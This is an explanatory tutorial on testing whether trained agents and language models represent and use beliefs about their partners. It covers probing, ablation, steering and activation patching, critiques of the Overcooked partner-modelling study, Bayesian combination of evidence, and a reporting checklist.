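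Ablation removes the information to test whether the cook uses it. The researcher takes the direction in which hidden states differ between fast and slow partners, sets each state's position along it to the average over all partners, and lets the network continue. If the cook now treats fast and slow partners alike, its earlier difference in behaviour depended on that direction. However, the edit can also change behaviour by damaging the network, so the researcher should remove random directions with similar variation for comparison. If ablating the original direction doesn't change the cook's behaviour, the cook may not use the information, or it may have another copy. Training a new linear probe on the edited states checks for copies that such a probe can find. Masking an attended partner is a related test, but it removes everything the network receives from that partner through attention.

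Steering adds information to the hidden state. For example, while the cook works with a slow partner, the researcher adds α times the "fast" direction and checks whether the cook fetches plates early. The researcher has to predict a specific change, because a large enough vector in almost any direction will alter behaviour somehow. Subtracting the "fast" direction should have the opposite effect, and adding a random vector of the same size should have neither effect. Success shows that the direction can influence the action, but failure may only mean that the researcher chose the wrong direction, layer or strength.

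Patching takes the new values from a real episode, which avoids having to choose α:

1. Run the cook with a slow partner and, in a matched kitchen, with a fast one.
2. Save both hidden states at the same moment.
3. Replace part of the slow-partner state with the corresponding part of the fast-partner state.
4. Let the network choose an action and compare its probabilities with those from both original runs.

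In the earlier matched-state example, the cook fetched a plate with probability 0.20 after a slow partner and 0.55 after a fast one. If patching raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.48, it closes 80% of the gap (0.28 / 0.35). Patching between two runs with fast partners should change little. The researcher should also check the other actions, because a patch that also makes the cook abandon a burning pot has changed more than the cook's estimate of its partner.

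### Transformers trained on interacting automata

The most precise test of this kind so far uses a task in which the correct belief about each agent is known exactly. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) let two automata, each with two or three hidden states, exchange symbols. At every step, each automaton receives the other's latest symbol, changes state at random according to fixed probabilities, and emits its own symbol. A small transformer, the type of network behind language models, reads both automata's symbols and learns to predict the next pair.

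An observer can't see each automaton's state but can use Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each possible state. These probabilities are the observer's belief about that automaton. If an automaton is equally likely to be in state A or B, and emits "1" with probability 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B, seeing a "1" raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.8. The observer then adjusts the probabilities for a possible change of state and updates them again when the next symbol arrives.

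Ehrlich and colleagues proved that if an observer's beliefs about the two automata start out independent, they stay independent as long as the observer sees both streams of symbols. The observer can then keep a separate belief about each automaton instead of a probability for every combination of states. This takes 5 numbers instead of 11 in the main experiment, and 24 instead of 728 with three automata in a ring.

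The researchers trained linear probes on 80% of the sequences to read both beliefs from the transformer's last layer, then tested them on the other 20%. They measured the fit with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average. By the end of training, R² was at least 0.992 for both automata. A probe for beliefs from other, shuffled sequences failed, and a probe for the belief two steps earlier did much worse than one for the current belief.

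A fit of 0.992 is less remarkable than it sounds, though. When the researchers swapped the automata's roles, R² was already at least 0.83 before any training. The sequences are only eight steps long, and even random layers preserve much of the information in the last few symbols. The remaining error shrank by a factor of 40 to 280 with training, which is better evidence of learning.

To test whether the transformer used these beliefs, Ehrlich and colleagues patched them one at a time. They fitted a linear map from the two beliefs to the hidden state, which shows how the hidden state changes when one belief changes. They then took the belief about one automaton from another, randomly chosen sequence and used the map to write it into the last layer, leaving the belief about the other automaton unchanged. Bayes' rule gives the exact prediction for this combination of beliefs, even if no real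 sequence would produce it.

They scored each edit by how much of the mismatch with that prediction it removed:

closed gap = 1 − KL(edited output ‖ target) / KL(original output ‖ target)

On average, the edits closed about 98% of the gap, as measured by KL, the measure of mismatch that t-SNE also uses. A fall from 0.50 to 0.01 would be a reduction of that size. The average excludes the 22–30% of cases in which the old and new predictions were nearly the same. The researchers also wrote in beliefs partway between the old and the new. Halfway, the output was 16 to 56 times closer to the prediction for the blended belief than to either of the original predictions. The transformer had therefore learned how predictions vary with belief, and wasn't just switching between memorised cases.

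Patching did not always work. When one of the automata was a simple nonunifilar source, the edits closed 74% and 90% of the gap to the target output in one arrangement. In the other, they closed 69% of the gap for one automaton but widened it by 41% for its partner. A different way of writing in the partner's belief closed 14% of the gap instead. Overlap between the two beliefs' directions did not explain the failure, and the cause is still unknown.

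Ehrlich and colleagues report in the appendix that they could not patch reliably by reversing their probes, and needed the map from beliefs to hidden states instead. The probes sometimes relied on directions with little variation that correlated with the belief but had little effect on the output. An almost perfect probe can therefore identify the wrong direction for an intervention.

The researchers also made the edits just before the network's output, after all of its main computation. A good predictor must have the information that determines its predictions by that point, so we would expect changing that information to change the predictions. The experiment does show that the transformer stored the two beliefs in a form that let the researchers change one without disturbing the other.

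### How far this is from agents acting for reward

The transformer observes both automata but never acts, which makes it more like the ToMnet than like an agent that cooks. Its training directly rewards predicting both automata and so encourages tracking them, which training on reward for making soup may not do. The automata have a few states and no goals.

Two separate beliefs also don't show that the network has recognised two agents. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any process that produces two streams of symbols can be described as two automata responding to each other. The conveyor belt and the pot would fit this description, just as the cook and its partner do.

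The separation also depends on the observer seeing all the symbols. When the researchers hid one automaton's symbols, the ideal observer's beliefs became entangled and needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8. The number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the transformers' hidden states also rose, from 16 to an average of 27 or 28. A cook that often loses sight of its partner may therefore have no part of its memory that represents only the partner.

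Studies of agents that do act for reward give less encouraging results. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) trained recurrent agents in tasks with a hidden automaton and used linear probes to find 106 cases in which the agent represented the automaton's state poorly. Of these, 103 remained when a small non-linear network replaced the linear probe, so the probe's linearity wasn't the main cause. When the agents were probed on random play, 102 of the 106 remained, which rules out the agents' own behavior as the main cause. In one task, more informative observations and an added prediction loss brought both the representation and the reward close to the best possible.

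*SkyNet* (2026) reports a similar result in a card game. Probes on the standard agent predicted the total of an opponent's hidden cards no better than guessing the average would. With extra training losses for predicting relevant outcomes, R² reached 0.168, but only after the network had taken the player's own perspective into account. Agents that learn from reward alone may rarely form a clear belief about each partner that researchers could patch.

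### Other people's beliefs in language models

Language models are trained to predict text that people write about and to each other, so tracking what others think should help them more than it helps the cook. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 find that language models encode this information but use it unreliably.

Sobotka and colleagues had three open-weight models, with 20 to 70 billion parameters, play three kinds of game: repeated two-choice games, a version of poker, and a word game in which one player secretly doesn't know the word. They used probes to read the model's estimate of what was hidden just before it chose its action. In four of five cases, the probes were more accurate than the model's answer when it was asked directly. The exception was the secret word, for which they used a cruder method than a trained probe.

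They then added the probe's weights to the hidden state to make the model act as if, say, its opponent held a stronger card. They compared the resulting action probabilities with those from games in which the opponent actually held one. In the repeated games, steering moved the model towards the right behaviour in around 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. For one model in poker, steering did no better than chance.

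Sobotka and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' beliefs only weakly influence their actions. But the finding by Ehrlich and colleagues suggests that the models may use their estimates through directions this method did not change, because probe weights can be a poor guide to where an edit will have an effect.

The researchers also calculated, without steering the model, which action would have the highest payoff if the probe's estimate were right. In about 95% of the repeated games, choosing that action would have produced a higher payoff than the model's own play. For Llama 3.1 70B, this choice would have captured 96.2% of the available improvement.

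This is good evidence that the models play worse than they could with the information they have. It is weaker evidence that they hold a belief and fail to act on it, because the estimate is of how often the opponent chooses each action, the one property that the baseline could recover almost as well from the prompt. Someone who counted the opponent's moves would presumably also have beaten the model.

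Probe accuracy can fall while play improves. When the models had to identify an opponent's type, probes were least accurate in the version that required the most steps of reasoning, but the larger models chose the best action most often in that version. They may have reacted to the opponent's moves and the payoffs without working out the type.

With language models, the surface cue a probe is most likely to pick up is the wording of a story. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026), which reports that models represent what a speaker means more reliably than they act on it, controls for wording. It matches the wording of its examples across different intentions, tests each probe on a phrasing left out of its training, and compares the probe with a classifier given only which words occur. If that classifier does as well as the probe, the probe may be detecting only vocabulary, not intention.

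*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) trained a separate probe for every attention head in models that process images and text. In a simple grid world, probes on many heads accurately decoded whether a character's belief was true or false. But when so many heads are searched, the best score can be high by chance. If 1,000 heads contained nothing useful and each probe was tested on 100 two-way questions, the best would still score about 66%. The researcher should therefore choose the head on one set of stories and report its accuracy on another.

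*Decomposing Theory of Mind* (Chulo and Joshi, 2025) combined steering with probes. Steering a small model, Gemma-3-4B, raised its accuracy on questions about beliefs from 32.5% to 46.7%. Probes for 45 kinds of mental activity showed more "emotion perception" and less "questioning" in the steered model, and the paper concludes that emotional understanding causes the improvement. But steering could change the accuracy and the probe readings independently. If the paper's explanation is right, the improvement should disappear when researchers apply the same steering but hold the emotion-related directions at their original values.

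Li, Shi and Deng (2026), in *CoSToM*, read beliefs with a second copy of the model in place of a linear probe. One copy processes a dialogue, such as a negotiation over food, water and firewood. The researchers take its activations at one layer and insert them into the other copy, which then answers a question about what a speaker believes, wants or intends. These are some of the results for Llama-3-8B, where "unmodified" is the model's accuracy without any transfer:

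| Source of the activations | Agent 1's desires | Agent 1's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 39.8% | 19.6% |
| Layer 0 | 37.4% | 24.1% |
| Layer 2 | 40.8% | 25.0% |
| Layer 10 | 22.4% | 11.5% |
| Layer 24 | 2.4% | 8.9% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the model encodes mental states mainly in its early layers. But activations at layer 0 are still close to the words of the dialogue, and the second copy is a complete language model that can work out the answer from them. One would expect accuracy close to the unmodified model's even if the early layers merely passed on the text. The drop at later layers may mean that the second copy can't use those activations, even if they contain the answer. The researchers also trained linear classifiers on each layer and found the same concentration in the early layers. The classifiers avoid this problem but still need a comparison with the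 words alone.

The study's "steering" is a form of training in which the researchers adjust the early layers until the second copy gives the correct answers. This raised accuracy on agent 1's desires, as read from layer 24, from 2.4% to 51.5%. The result shows that training on correct answers can put the information in that layer, but not that the original model had it and used it.

Three graduate students also rated the trained model's dialogue higher, without knowing which system had written which reply. They scored its grasp of the other speaker's mind at 0.485 out of 1, compared with 0.165 for the original Llama-3 and 0.310 for a version with training in all layers. But under the scoring guide, only replies with explicit phrases such as "You believe that..." get full marks, and replies with no psychological wording get zero. A negotiator who offered what the other side wanted without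 mentioning their thoughts or wishes could therefore score zero. Ratings of negotiation strategy are less open to this objection, and there the trained model's lead over the version with training in all layers was much smaller, at 0.595 against 0.560.

### Effects through a pathway the model does not normally use

Even a successful patch may say little about how the unedited network works. Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen in a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units have these values:

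h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

The output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Unit h₁ carries the input but does not affect the output. Changing h₂ would change the output, but h₂ is always 0, so the input affects the output only through h₃.

Suppose a researcher patches the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally, using a base input of 1 and a source input of 3. The hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 3). The patch changes the base state to (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, which matches the output for the source input even though the patch did not change h₃. The variation in h₁ has activated h₂, a pathway that is normally dormant.

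In the kitchen, h₁ could be a number that tracks the partner's speed but affects nothing, and h₂ could be a number that controls whether the cook fetches plates but doesn't change unless patched. Patching a mixture of the two would make the cook appear to use its partner's speed.

To detect this illusion, the researcher splits the patched direction into the part that the next layer responds to and the part it ignores, then patches only the first part. In the toy network, copying h₂ alone changes nothing because h₂ is 0 in both runs. A surviving effect would have been evidence against an illusion. The researcher can also check how much each part varies across normal inputs, since a dormant part hardly varies.

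Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such effects can be meaningful because they may reveal latent causal structure in the network. This is a fair point if the question is what the network could do, but a pathway that only an edit can activate isn't evidence that the cook actually uses its partner's speed.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, measure the problem by comparing every patch of a learned direction with a patch of the whole hidden state at the same place. The whole-state patch requires no training and transfers only what the network computed there. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so if the whole state shifts the output by 10 and one part shifts it by 14, the rest must shift it back by 4.

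Methods that learn a direction by rewarding a larger effect tend to find parts like this. In a model that judged whether a film review was positive or negative, patching a learned direction just before the output moved the answer 2.98 times as far as patching the whole state. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the effect of the full change of input. Inside the network, patching a learned direction sometimes had an effect where patching the whole state had none, mostly by changing the attention patterns in later layers.

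A researcher needs to run both this check and the one from Makelov and colleagues. In the three-unit network, the misleading patch has exactly the same effect as patching the whole state, so comparing the sizes of the two effects would not reveal the problem.

The objection applies less to the patches by Ehrlich and colleagues than to most. They fitted their directions to the hidden states rather than training them to produce an effect, and they scored each edit against an exact prediction, so an edit that moved the output too far would have counted as an error.

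For the cook, the matched-state test provides the whole-state comparison. The current observation is the same after a fast and a slow partner, so copying the entire hidden state from one run to the other reproduces the other run's action probabilities exactly. In the earlier example, this copying shifted the probabilities by a total variation distance of 0.35. If patching a learned "speed" direction shifts them by 0.60, at least part of that effect comes from how the researcher chose the direction. The difference between the average hidden states after fast and slow partners is a safer first choice, because it hasn't been trained to change the cook's behaviour.

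## Combining the evidence in one judgement

Many claims about agents that learn from reward come without a patching experiment, so readers have to judge them from behaviour, plots and probes. The Overcooked study by Mon-Williams and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) is a good example to work through because it has all three. They claim that agents trained only to make soup develop structured internal representations of their partners' abilities.

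### The design of the Overcooked study

The agent shares a kitchen of at most five by five tiles with a partner that can do two subtasks, putting ingredients into a pot and serving soup. Partners differ in their cooldown for each subtask, which is the number of time steps between actions. A lower cooldown means a faster partner. For training, the researchers drew both cooldowns independently from 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9. For testing, they drew them from 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10. Although 2 and 3 occur in both lists, the agent had met none of the 24 test partners before, according to the appendix. Cooldowns of 0 and 10 also lie slightly outside the training range.

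The agent has an extra action that sets which subtask the partner works on, so it has a reason to find out what each partner does well. The agent's cooldown was 2 for both subtasks. According to the appendix, faster agents settled on a policy that ignored the partner, and slower ones struggled to learn a good policy. The results therefore come from a kitchen the researchers had tuned to make the partner's abilities matter.

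They compared this agent with three others:

- a feedforward agent, which has no memory;
- a single-partner agent, which has a memory but trained with one fixed partner;
- a non-influential agent, which trained with varied partners but couldn't choose their subtask.

To avoid unlucky training runs, Mon-Williams and colleagues trained with five random seeds per layout and kept the agent with the highest average reward. The results describe the best of five agents and don't show how often this kind of training produces a similar agent.

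### Task allocation

The researchers first tested behaviour, using five layouts, eight combinations of partner speeds and ten seeds. The agent trained with varied partners made more soup and allocated work better than the feedforward and single-partner agents. The more a partner's speeds favoured ingredients over serving, the more time that partner spent on ingredients, and this correlation was stronger than with the other two agents. The study graphs the correlations but does not give their values.

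A fixed routine that treats all partners alike can't explain this result, because it would produce no correlation. A simple reaction to the state of the kitchen can't explain it either. Suppose the agent assigns its partner to ingredients whenever a pot is short of onions. A partner that is slow with onions leaves the pot short for longer, so that partner would tend to spend more time on the subtask it does badly, and the correlation would have the opposite sign.

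But a slightly better rule would work. The agent could leave its partner on a subtask as long as the partner keeps acting, and switch the partner to the other subtask after five idle steps. A partner with a cooldown of 2 for ingredients and 8 for serving would soon end up on ingredients and stay there. The agent would need to remember only the current assignment and the number of idle steps. It wouldn't need to estimate how good the partner is at either subtask. The feedforward agent can't count idle steps, so we would also expect its poor results under this rule.

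### UMAP plots and probes

Mon-Williams and colleagues recorded the hidden states of three recurrent agents over 4,600 episodes each (46 partners in five layouts, with 20 seeds per combination). They averaged the hidden state over the last 50 steps of each episode, projected the averages with UMAP, and coloured each dot by the difference between the partner's two speeds. The five test cooldowns allow only 25 combinations, so at least 21 of the 46 partners had speeds from outside the test list. If some of those partners came from training, the plots include familiar partners as well as unfamiliar ones.

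The researchers see a lot of structure for the full version of the agent, less for the single-partner agent and least for the non-influential one. One dot per episode is a sound choice, but they judged the structure by eye and report no score for it in the original space. A hidden state that held only "my partner is on ingredients" would also separate the colours, because the agent has usually had time to settle on an assignment by the last 50 steps, and the difference in speed determines which assignment is best. Colouring the same dots by the partner's current subtask would show how much of the structure the assignment accounts for.

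The probes are more informative because they can be wrong. Each probe predicts the partner's speed at one subtask from the hidden states averaged between the start of the episode and time t. At the start, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers, so the opening position doesn't reveal which partner the agent has. Accuracy then rose for all three agents. The study again gives the accuracies only in a graph, but their order is clear:

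| Recurrent agent | Partners in training | Who sets the partner's subtask | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | Varied | The agent | Highest |
| Single-partner | One | The agent | Intermediate |
| Non-influential | Varied | The environment | Lowest |

Averaging the hidden states could produce the rise in accuracy without memory, even though the rise looks like an agent getting to know its partner. If each hidden state reflected only the current view, the average over 200 steps would still show how often the partner carried an onion and how often the pot was full. Probes on the averaged observations, or on the feedforward agent's averaged activations, would show how much of the rise comes from averaging.

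The probes also had an easier task because every partner appears in both the training set (16 of its 20 seeds) and the test set (the other four). The only baseline is random numbers, with no untrained network for comparison.

Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues ran that control for their opponent-modelling method. They trained a linear classifier on 1,600 episodes to identify the opponent from the agent's embeddings and tested it on another 400. They also trained and tested a classifier in the same way on embeddings from a recurrent encoder with random weights. Accuracy was higher with the trained embeddings in all three environments. In a simplified version of poker, accuracy with the random encoder was near chance, so nearly all the recoverable information about the opponent came from training.

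### The agent's own plan as a rival explanation

The most serious rival explanation for the probe results is that the hidden state contains the agent's plan for allocating work and no separate estimate of the partner's abilities. Such a plan can be surprisingly useful to a probe. Suppose a probe has to say which of the five test cooldowns a partner has for ingredients. Guessing is right 20% of the time. Now suppose the hidden state reveals only which subtask the partner does faster. Of the 20 possible pairs of unequal cooldowns, ten belong to partners that are faster with ingredients, and in four of those ten the ingredients cooldown is 0. Always answering "0" for these partners is right 40% of the time, and always answering "10" for the others does equally well. The plan alone therefore doubles the accuracy. (The study's own measure also takes account of how far off a wrong answer is, so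 its figures would differ.)

Comparing the three agents doesn't remove this problem. Mon-Williams and colleagues read the order in the table as evidence that control over allocation pushes an agent to represent its partners. But we would expect the same order if the probes were detecting plans. The full version's plans follow the partner's speeds closely, the single-partner agent's plans follow them less closely, and the non-influential agent makes no such plans.

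The non-influential agent may also have had less to learn from, because its partner apparently changed subtask only once, halfway through. Until then, the agent had no evidence about the partner's speed at the other subtask, however well it had learned to use such evidence. Feeding the same recorded episodes to all three networks would remove this difference.

A researcher could test whether an agent represents its partner's abilities or only its own plan by comparing partners that should get the same assignment. One partner might have cooldowns of 2 for ingredients and 3 for serving, and another 2 and 10. Both should work on ingredients. A script would first put each partner on both subtasks for 100 steps, so that the agent sees how fast each partner serves. If a probe of the agent's hidden state can then distinguish these partners in matched kitchens where the agent is about to make the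 same assignment, the hidden state contains more than the plan.

### The partner switch and the agents without vision

In a second experiment, Mon-Williams and colleagues trained an agent in 600-step episodes, half of which included a change of partner at a random point 30% to 70% of the way through. In the test, which covered three layouts, a partner that was fast at serving always replaced one that was fast with ingredients at step 300. Soup production recovered after the change, and the agent shifted its partner's role from mostly preparing ingredients to mostly serving. In a UMAP plot, the average hidden states moved from roughly the region of episodes with the first kind of partner to the region of episodes with the second.

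This rules out an agent that chooses an assignment early and keeps it whatever happens. It doesn't rule out the rule about idle steps, which would also switch the new partner to serving once it slowed down. All the plotted changes go in the same direction, so an agent that always moved its partner to serving around the middle of the episode would look similar, although its training gave it no reason to do so. Plotting allocation for changes in the opposite direction would show whether the agent does this. Some of the accompanying videos show such changes, but they use one seed per layout. The appendix describes the videos as showing generalisation to "new human collaborators", though the partners in these experiments were all artificial.

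In the third experiment, the agent could not see the kitchen and received only its own position, orientation and whatever it was holding. The partner now only prepared ingredients, and partners differed in how often they acted at random. The researchers tested six new partners, which acted at random 0%, 5%, 10%, 90%, 95% or 100% of the time, in five layouts with ten seeds each.

| Agent without vision | Average soups per episode |
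|---|---|
| Recurrent, trained with varied partners | 9.43 |
| Recurrent, trained with one partner | 5.8 |
| Feedforward | 1.08 |

The agent clearly doesn't need to see its partner to adapt, but it may only need to remember what happened on its last trip to the pot. If it came away with soup, it serves and returns for more, and if it came away with nothing, it fetches onions. It would then be remembering its own experience, which depends on the partner just as the rate of onions does. The test partners were also either very reliable or very erratic, so two routines would be enough to adapt to them. Partners that act at random half the time would be a harder test. Soup counts can't show whether the agent remembers something about its partner or only its own experience, so the researchers' statement that "structured partner modelling" also emerges without vision goes further than these figures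 support.

### The missing intervention

None of these experiments changed the hidden state directly. Changing the partner halfway through is an intervention on the environment. It shows that partners affect what the agent does, but not which part of the hidden state carries the effect. Joshi and colleagues arrange such questions on a ladder. The lowest rung is whether two things go together, and the next is whether changing one changes the other. Evidence from a lower rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one. The study provides second-rung evidence that the partner affects behaviour, but only lowest-rung evidence about the role of the hidden state.

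Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest an intervention for future work, in which an agent would start an episode with the final hidden state from an earlier one and researchers would check whether the agent adapts faster to the same partner. This would test whether the memory is useful. But the whole hidden state includes the agent's plan as well as any estimate of the partner, so faster adaptation wouldn't show which of the two helped.

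A more selective patch might show whether the agent uses information about how well its partner serves. The researcher could take the part of the hidden state that differs between partners with cooldowns of (2, 3) and (2, 10), and patch it from one episode into the other. Every pot would already be full of cooked soup, so only serving would be useful. The agent should leave some of the serving to a partner that serves quickly, but do nearly all of it itself when the partner is slow. If the patch changes this division of labour, the agent is using information about its partner's serving.

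The researcher would have to let the game continue after the patch. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that changing one agent's action in a shared environment also changes the history on which every agent's later decisions depend. The study therefore compares single outputs under matched conditions and keeps its ablation running while the agents continue to play. In the kitchen, a patch that raises the probability of delegating by 0.1 at one step might not matter if the agent takes the task back two steps later, or it might change the whole episode.

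The behaviour claim, that the agent allocates work according to its partner, is well supported so far. The information claim holds in the minimal sense that researchers can use probes to recover something about the partner's speed, but they can't tell from this study how much of that information is there because of training. Memory almost certainly plays some part in the allocation, given the response to new partners and the weak results without memory, but this doesn't establish the use claim, that the agent uses an estimate of its partner's ability. The behaviour transfers to new combinations of speeds, including some slightly outside the training range, but nobody has shown that an internal estimate transfers with it. It is fair to say that the agent remembers how its partner has been doing and allocates work accordingly. It may also represent how good its partner is at each subtask, but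 that needs further tests.

### Putting the strands together

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine several results:

odds after = odds before × P(result if the claim is true) / P(result if the claim is false)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. The following numbers are invented to show the arithmetic and are not estimates for the Overcooked study.

Suppose a reader starts with odds of 1 to 4, or a probability of 20%, that a claim is true. Then a plot shows clusters. If such clusters appear in 80% of cases when the claim is true and 60% when it's false, the likelihood ratio is 1.33, which raises the odds to 1 to 3, or 25%. Next, an intervention changes behaviour as predicted. If this happens in 70% of cases when the claim is true and 5% when it's false, the likelihood ratio is 14, which raises the odds to 14 to 3, or about 82%.

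The intervention is much stronger evidence than the plot because it would probably have failed if the claim were false, whereas the plot would probably have shown clusters either way.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the results are independent once we know whether the claim is true, and results that share a nuisance variable are not. Suppose that when the claim is false, clusters appear exactly when the agent has different plans for different partners, and that a probe succeeds in the same cases. Once the reader has seen the clusters, the probe is certain to succeed even if the claim is false, so its success can't make the claim any more likely. A reader who multiplied by 1.33 for each of ten analyses of the same hidden states would go from 20% to about 82%, the same probability that the plot and the intervention gave together, even though nine of the ten analyses added no evidence.

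The UMAP plots and the probes in the Overcooked study use the same hidden states, and both could reflect the agent's plan. The correlation between speed and allocation measures the result of that plan, so the three results together are only slightly stronger evidence than one alone. The results from the agents without vision are more independent evidence, because their network receives different observations and does a different job, but they have their own rival explanation.

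Epidemiologists face the same problem when they can't run an experiment. *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) defines triangulation as combining approaches whose main sources of bias are different and largely unrelated. Several statistical methods applied to one dataset don't qualify, because they share its measurement errors and unmeasured confounders and so can all agree on a wrong answer. The approaches also have to address the same causal question, and researchers should state the direction in which each is likely to be biased. Ideally, some of the biases run in opposite directions. In the kitchen, a tendency to send the partner wherever work has piled up would weaken the correlation between speed and allocation, while a rule about idle steps would strengthen it. A result that held up in two tests, one subject to each bias, would be more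 convincing than a result from either test alone.

*A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* recommends that researchers choose complementary approaches in advance and carry them out together. Someone who has already collected the hidden states will be tempted to run another analysis on them, even when a single new experiment with matched partners would be more useful.

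### The case for direct interpretability, and the doubts

Poupart and colleagues argue that researchers should do more of this kind of work on trained multi-agent systems. Their term for it is direct interpretability, which covers methods that explain a trained network without changing its design. The alternative is to build agents from parts that people can understand, such as decision trees. Poupart and colleagues think such designs often perform worse, scale poorly to many agents, and may miss behaviour that emerges from interaction. Researchers can also use direct methods to examine agents that already exist.

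They sort the possible uses into three groups:

- For a single agent, the methods could find biases it has picked up from accidental correlations in training, or let designers edit its policy without retraining.
- For a group, they could identify agents with similar roles, measure each agent's contribution, decode learned messages or steer agents towards cooperation.
- For training, linear probes at successive checkpoints could show when an ability appears or disappears.

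Poupart and colleagues describe these directions as speculative and test none of them, but the Overcooked study supports part of their case. Its question was whether partner models emerge without a module designed for them, and researchers could not have answered it if they had built in an interpretable module. Probing the trained network at least gives researchers a way to start.

Their paper also lists limits. Nobody has a correct explanation to check the methods against, many of the resulting metrics have little predictive power, and researchers still need standard ways to evaluate them, including on unfamiliar data.

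*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes these doubts much further. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because the analysis didn't correct for the number of statistical tests, it found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to emotion. The paper argues that saliency maps, probes and even causal methods can likewise produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights. In the paper's demonstration, a probe on an untrained language model could partly tell positive film reviews from negative ones.

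Correcting for the number of tests would have prevented the false result in the salmon study, but it isn't enough here, because some effects are large compared with chance yet no larger than in a random network. The paper also notes that a network may contain several pathways, each sufficient to produce the same behaviour. Incompatible explanations can then pass the same test, and removing one pathway may not change the behaviour because another still produces it. The paper recommends comparing each result with a suitable alternative network, such as one with random weights, one with a single block of layers reset, or a partly trained checkpoint.

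*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates common methods on whether their claims can be shown to be false, whether others can reproduce them, and whether they predict anything new. Attention meets none of these criteria. Probing meets the reproducibility criterion and gets a "maybe" on the other two. These ratings are general, and a particular study can do better. For example, Iqbal and Sha used attention weights to make a claim about towers and rovers that could easily have turned out to be false.

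These doubts are a good reason to require controls, but not to abandon the methods. An untrained copy of the Overcooked agent is very easy to make. If probes on its hidden states were just as accurate, the claim that training produced the information would fail. If they were much less accurate, the study would be considerably stronger.

### What to conclude when strands disagree

The most common conflict is between a probe that succeeds and an intervention that fails. *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent? (Part 1)*, a personal blog post, describes one case. Two agents in a nine-by-seven grid have to reach separate goals through three corridors without colliding, and neither can see the other's goal. A probe predicted the partner's intended corridor from one agent's hidden state. Its macro F1, a score averaged over the three corridors, rose from 0.344 at the start, about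 chance, to 0.903 after five steps. But adding the probe's weights to the hidden state barely affected behaviour. Only one of the three corridor directions shifted the action probabilities more than a random vector did (1.35 times as much), and the agent didn't change its longer-term course.

The post suggests that the probe found a direction that predicts the corridor but that the policy doesn't use. This is plausible, but the probe result also needs checking. After five steps, the partner has probably moved towards its corridor, so the agent's hidden state may simply contain a copy of the partner's position. Both agents also share one network, which the post calls a massive confound. It is reasonable to conclude that the hidden state contains information that predicts the corridor, but nobody has yet shown that the agent uses it.

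An agent may use a representation of another agent even if steering it at one layer has no effect. In *They Infer What You Meant*, steering a language model at layer 24, where probes were most accurate, failed to make it act on what the speaker wanted, but steering at layer 30 worked. As the steering strength increased, the share of 60 requests in which the model honoured the speaker's intent rose from 0.65 to 0.82 and then 0.98. The researchers had also changed how they computed the steering direction, and they didn't test which change made the difference.

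The more likely an intervention was to work if the claim were true, the more its failure should lower confidence. In the invented example, the reader's probability was 25% before the intervention. If that intervention fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.30 / 0.95, or 0.32, and the probability drops to about 10%. For a badly aimed intervention that would work only 15% of the time even if the claim were true, the ratio is 0.85 / 0.95, or 0.89, and the probability drops only to about 23%. A researcher can estimate how likely an intervention is to work by first trying the method on something the agent certainly uses, such as whether it is holding an onion.

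The opposite conflict, in which an intervention works but a linear probe finds nothing, has two likely causes. The network may store the information in a form a linear probe can't read, or the edit may have activated a dormant pathway. A non-linear probe can test for the first cause, and patching with values from real episodes makes the second less likely.

If an agent's behaviour changes with its partner but neither probes nor interventions find evidence of the partner in its memory, the agent may be reacting to what it currently sees. A matched-state test can check this. When results conflict, the researcher should make the strongest claim that all the sound results support and report the failed test alongside it.

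### A reporting checklist

- State the claim, its strength, and the result that would have counted against it.
- Say how many agents you trained, how you chose the ones you describe, and how the others did.
- List the partners used for training, for testing and for fitting each probe, and mark any overlap.
- For every plot, name the vector, the time steps and the projection settings. Show the same dots coloured by the agent's own plan and by progress through the task.
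- Print probe accuracies as numbers, next to those for an untrained network and for the raw history of observations.
- For every intervention, say what you changed, what control you used and what happened in the rest of the episode. Add the assumptions needed to read the effect as causal.
- Say which results share episodes, hidden states or a nuisance variable.
- Report the analyses that found nothing.
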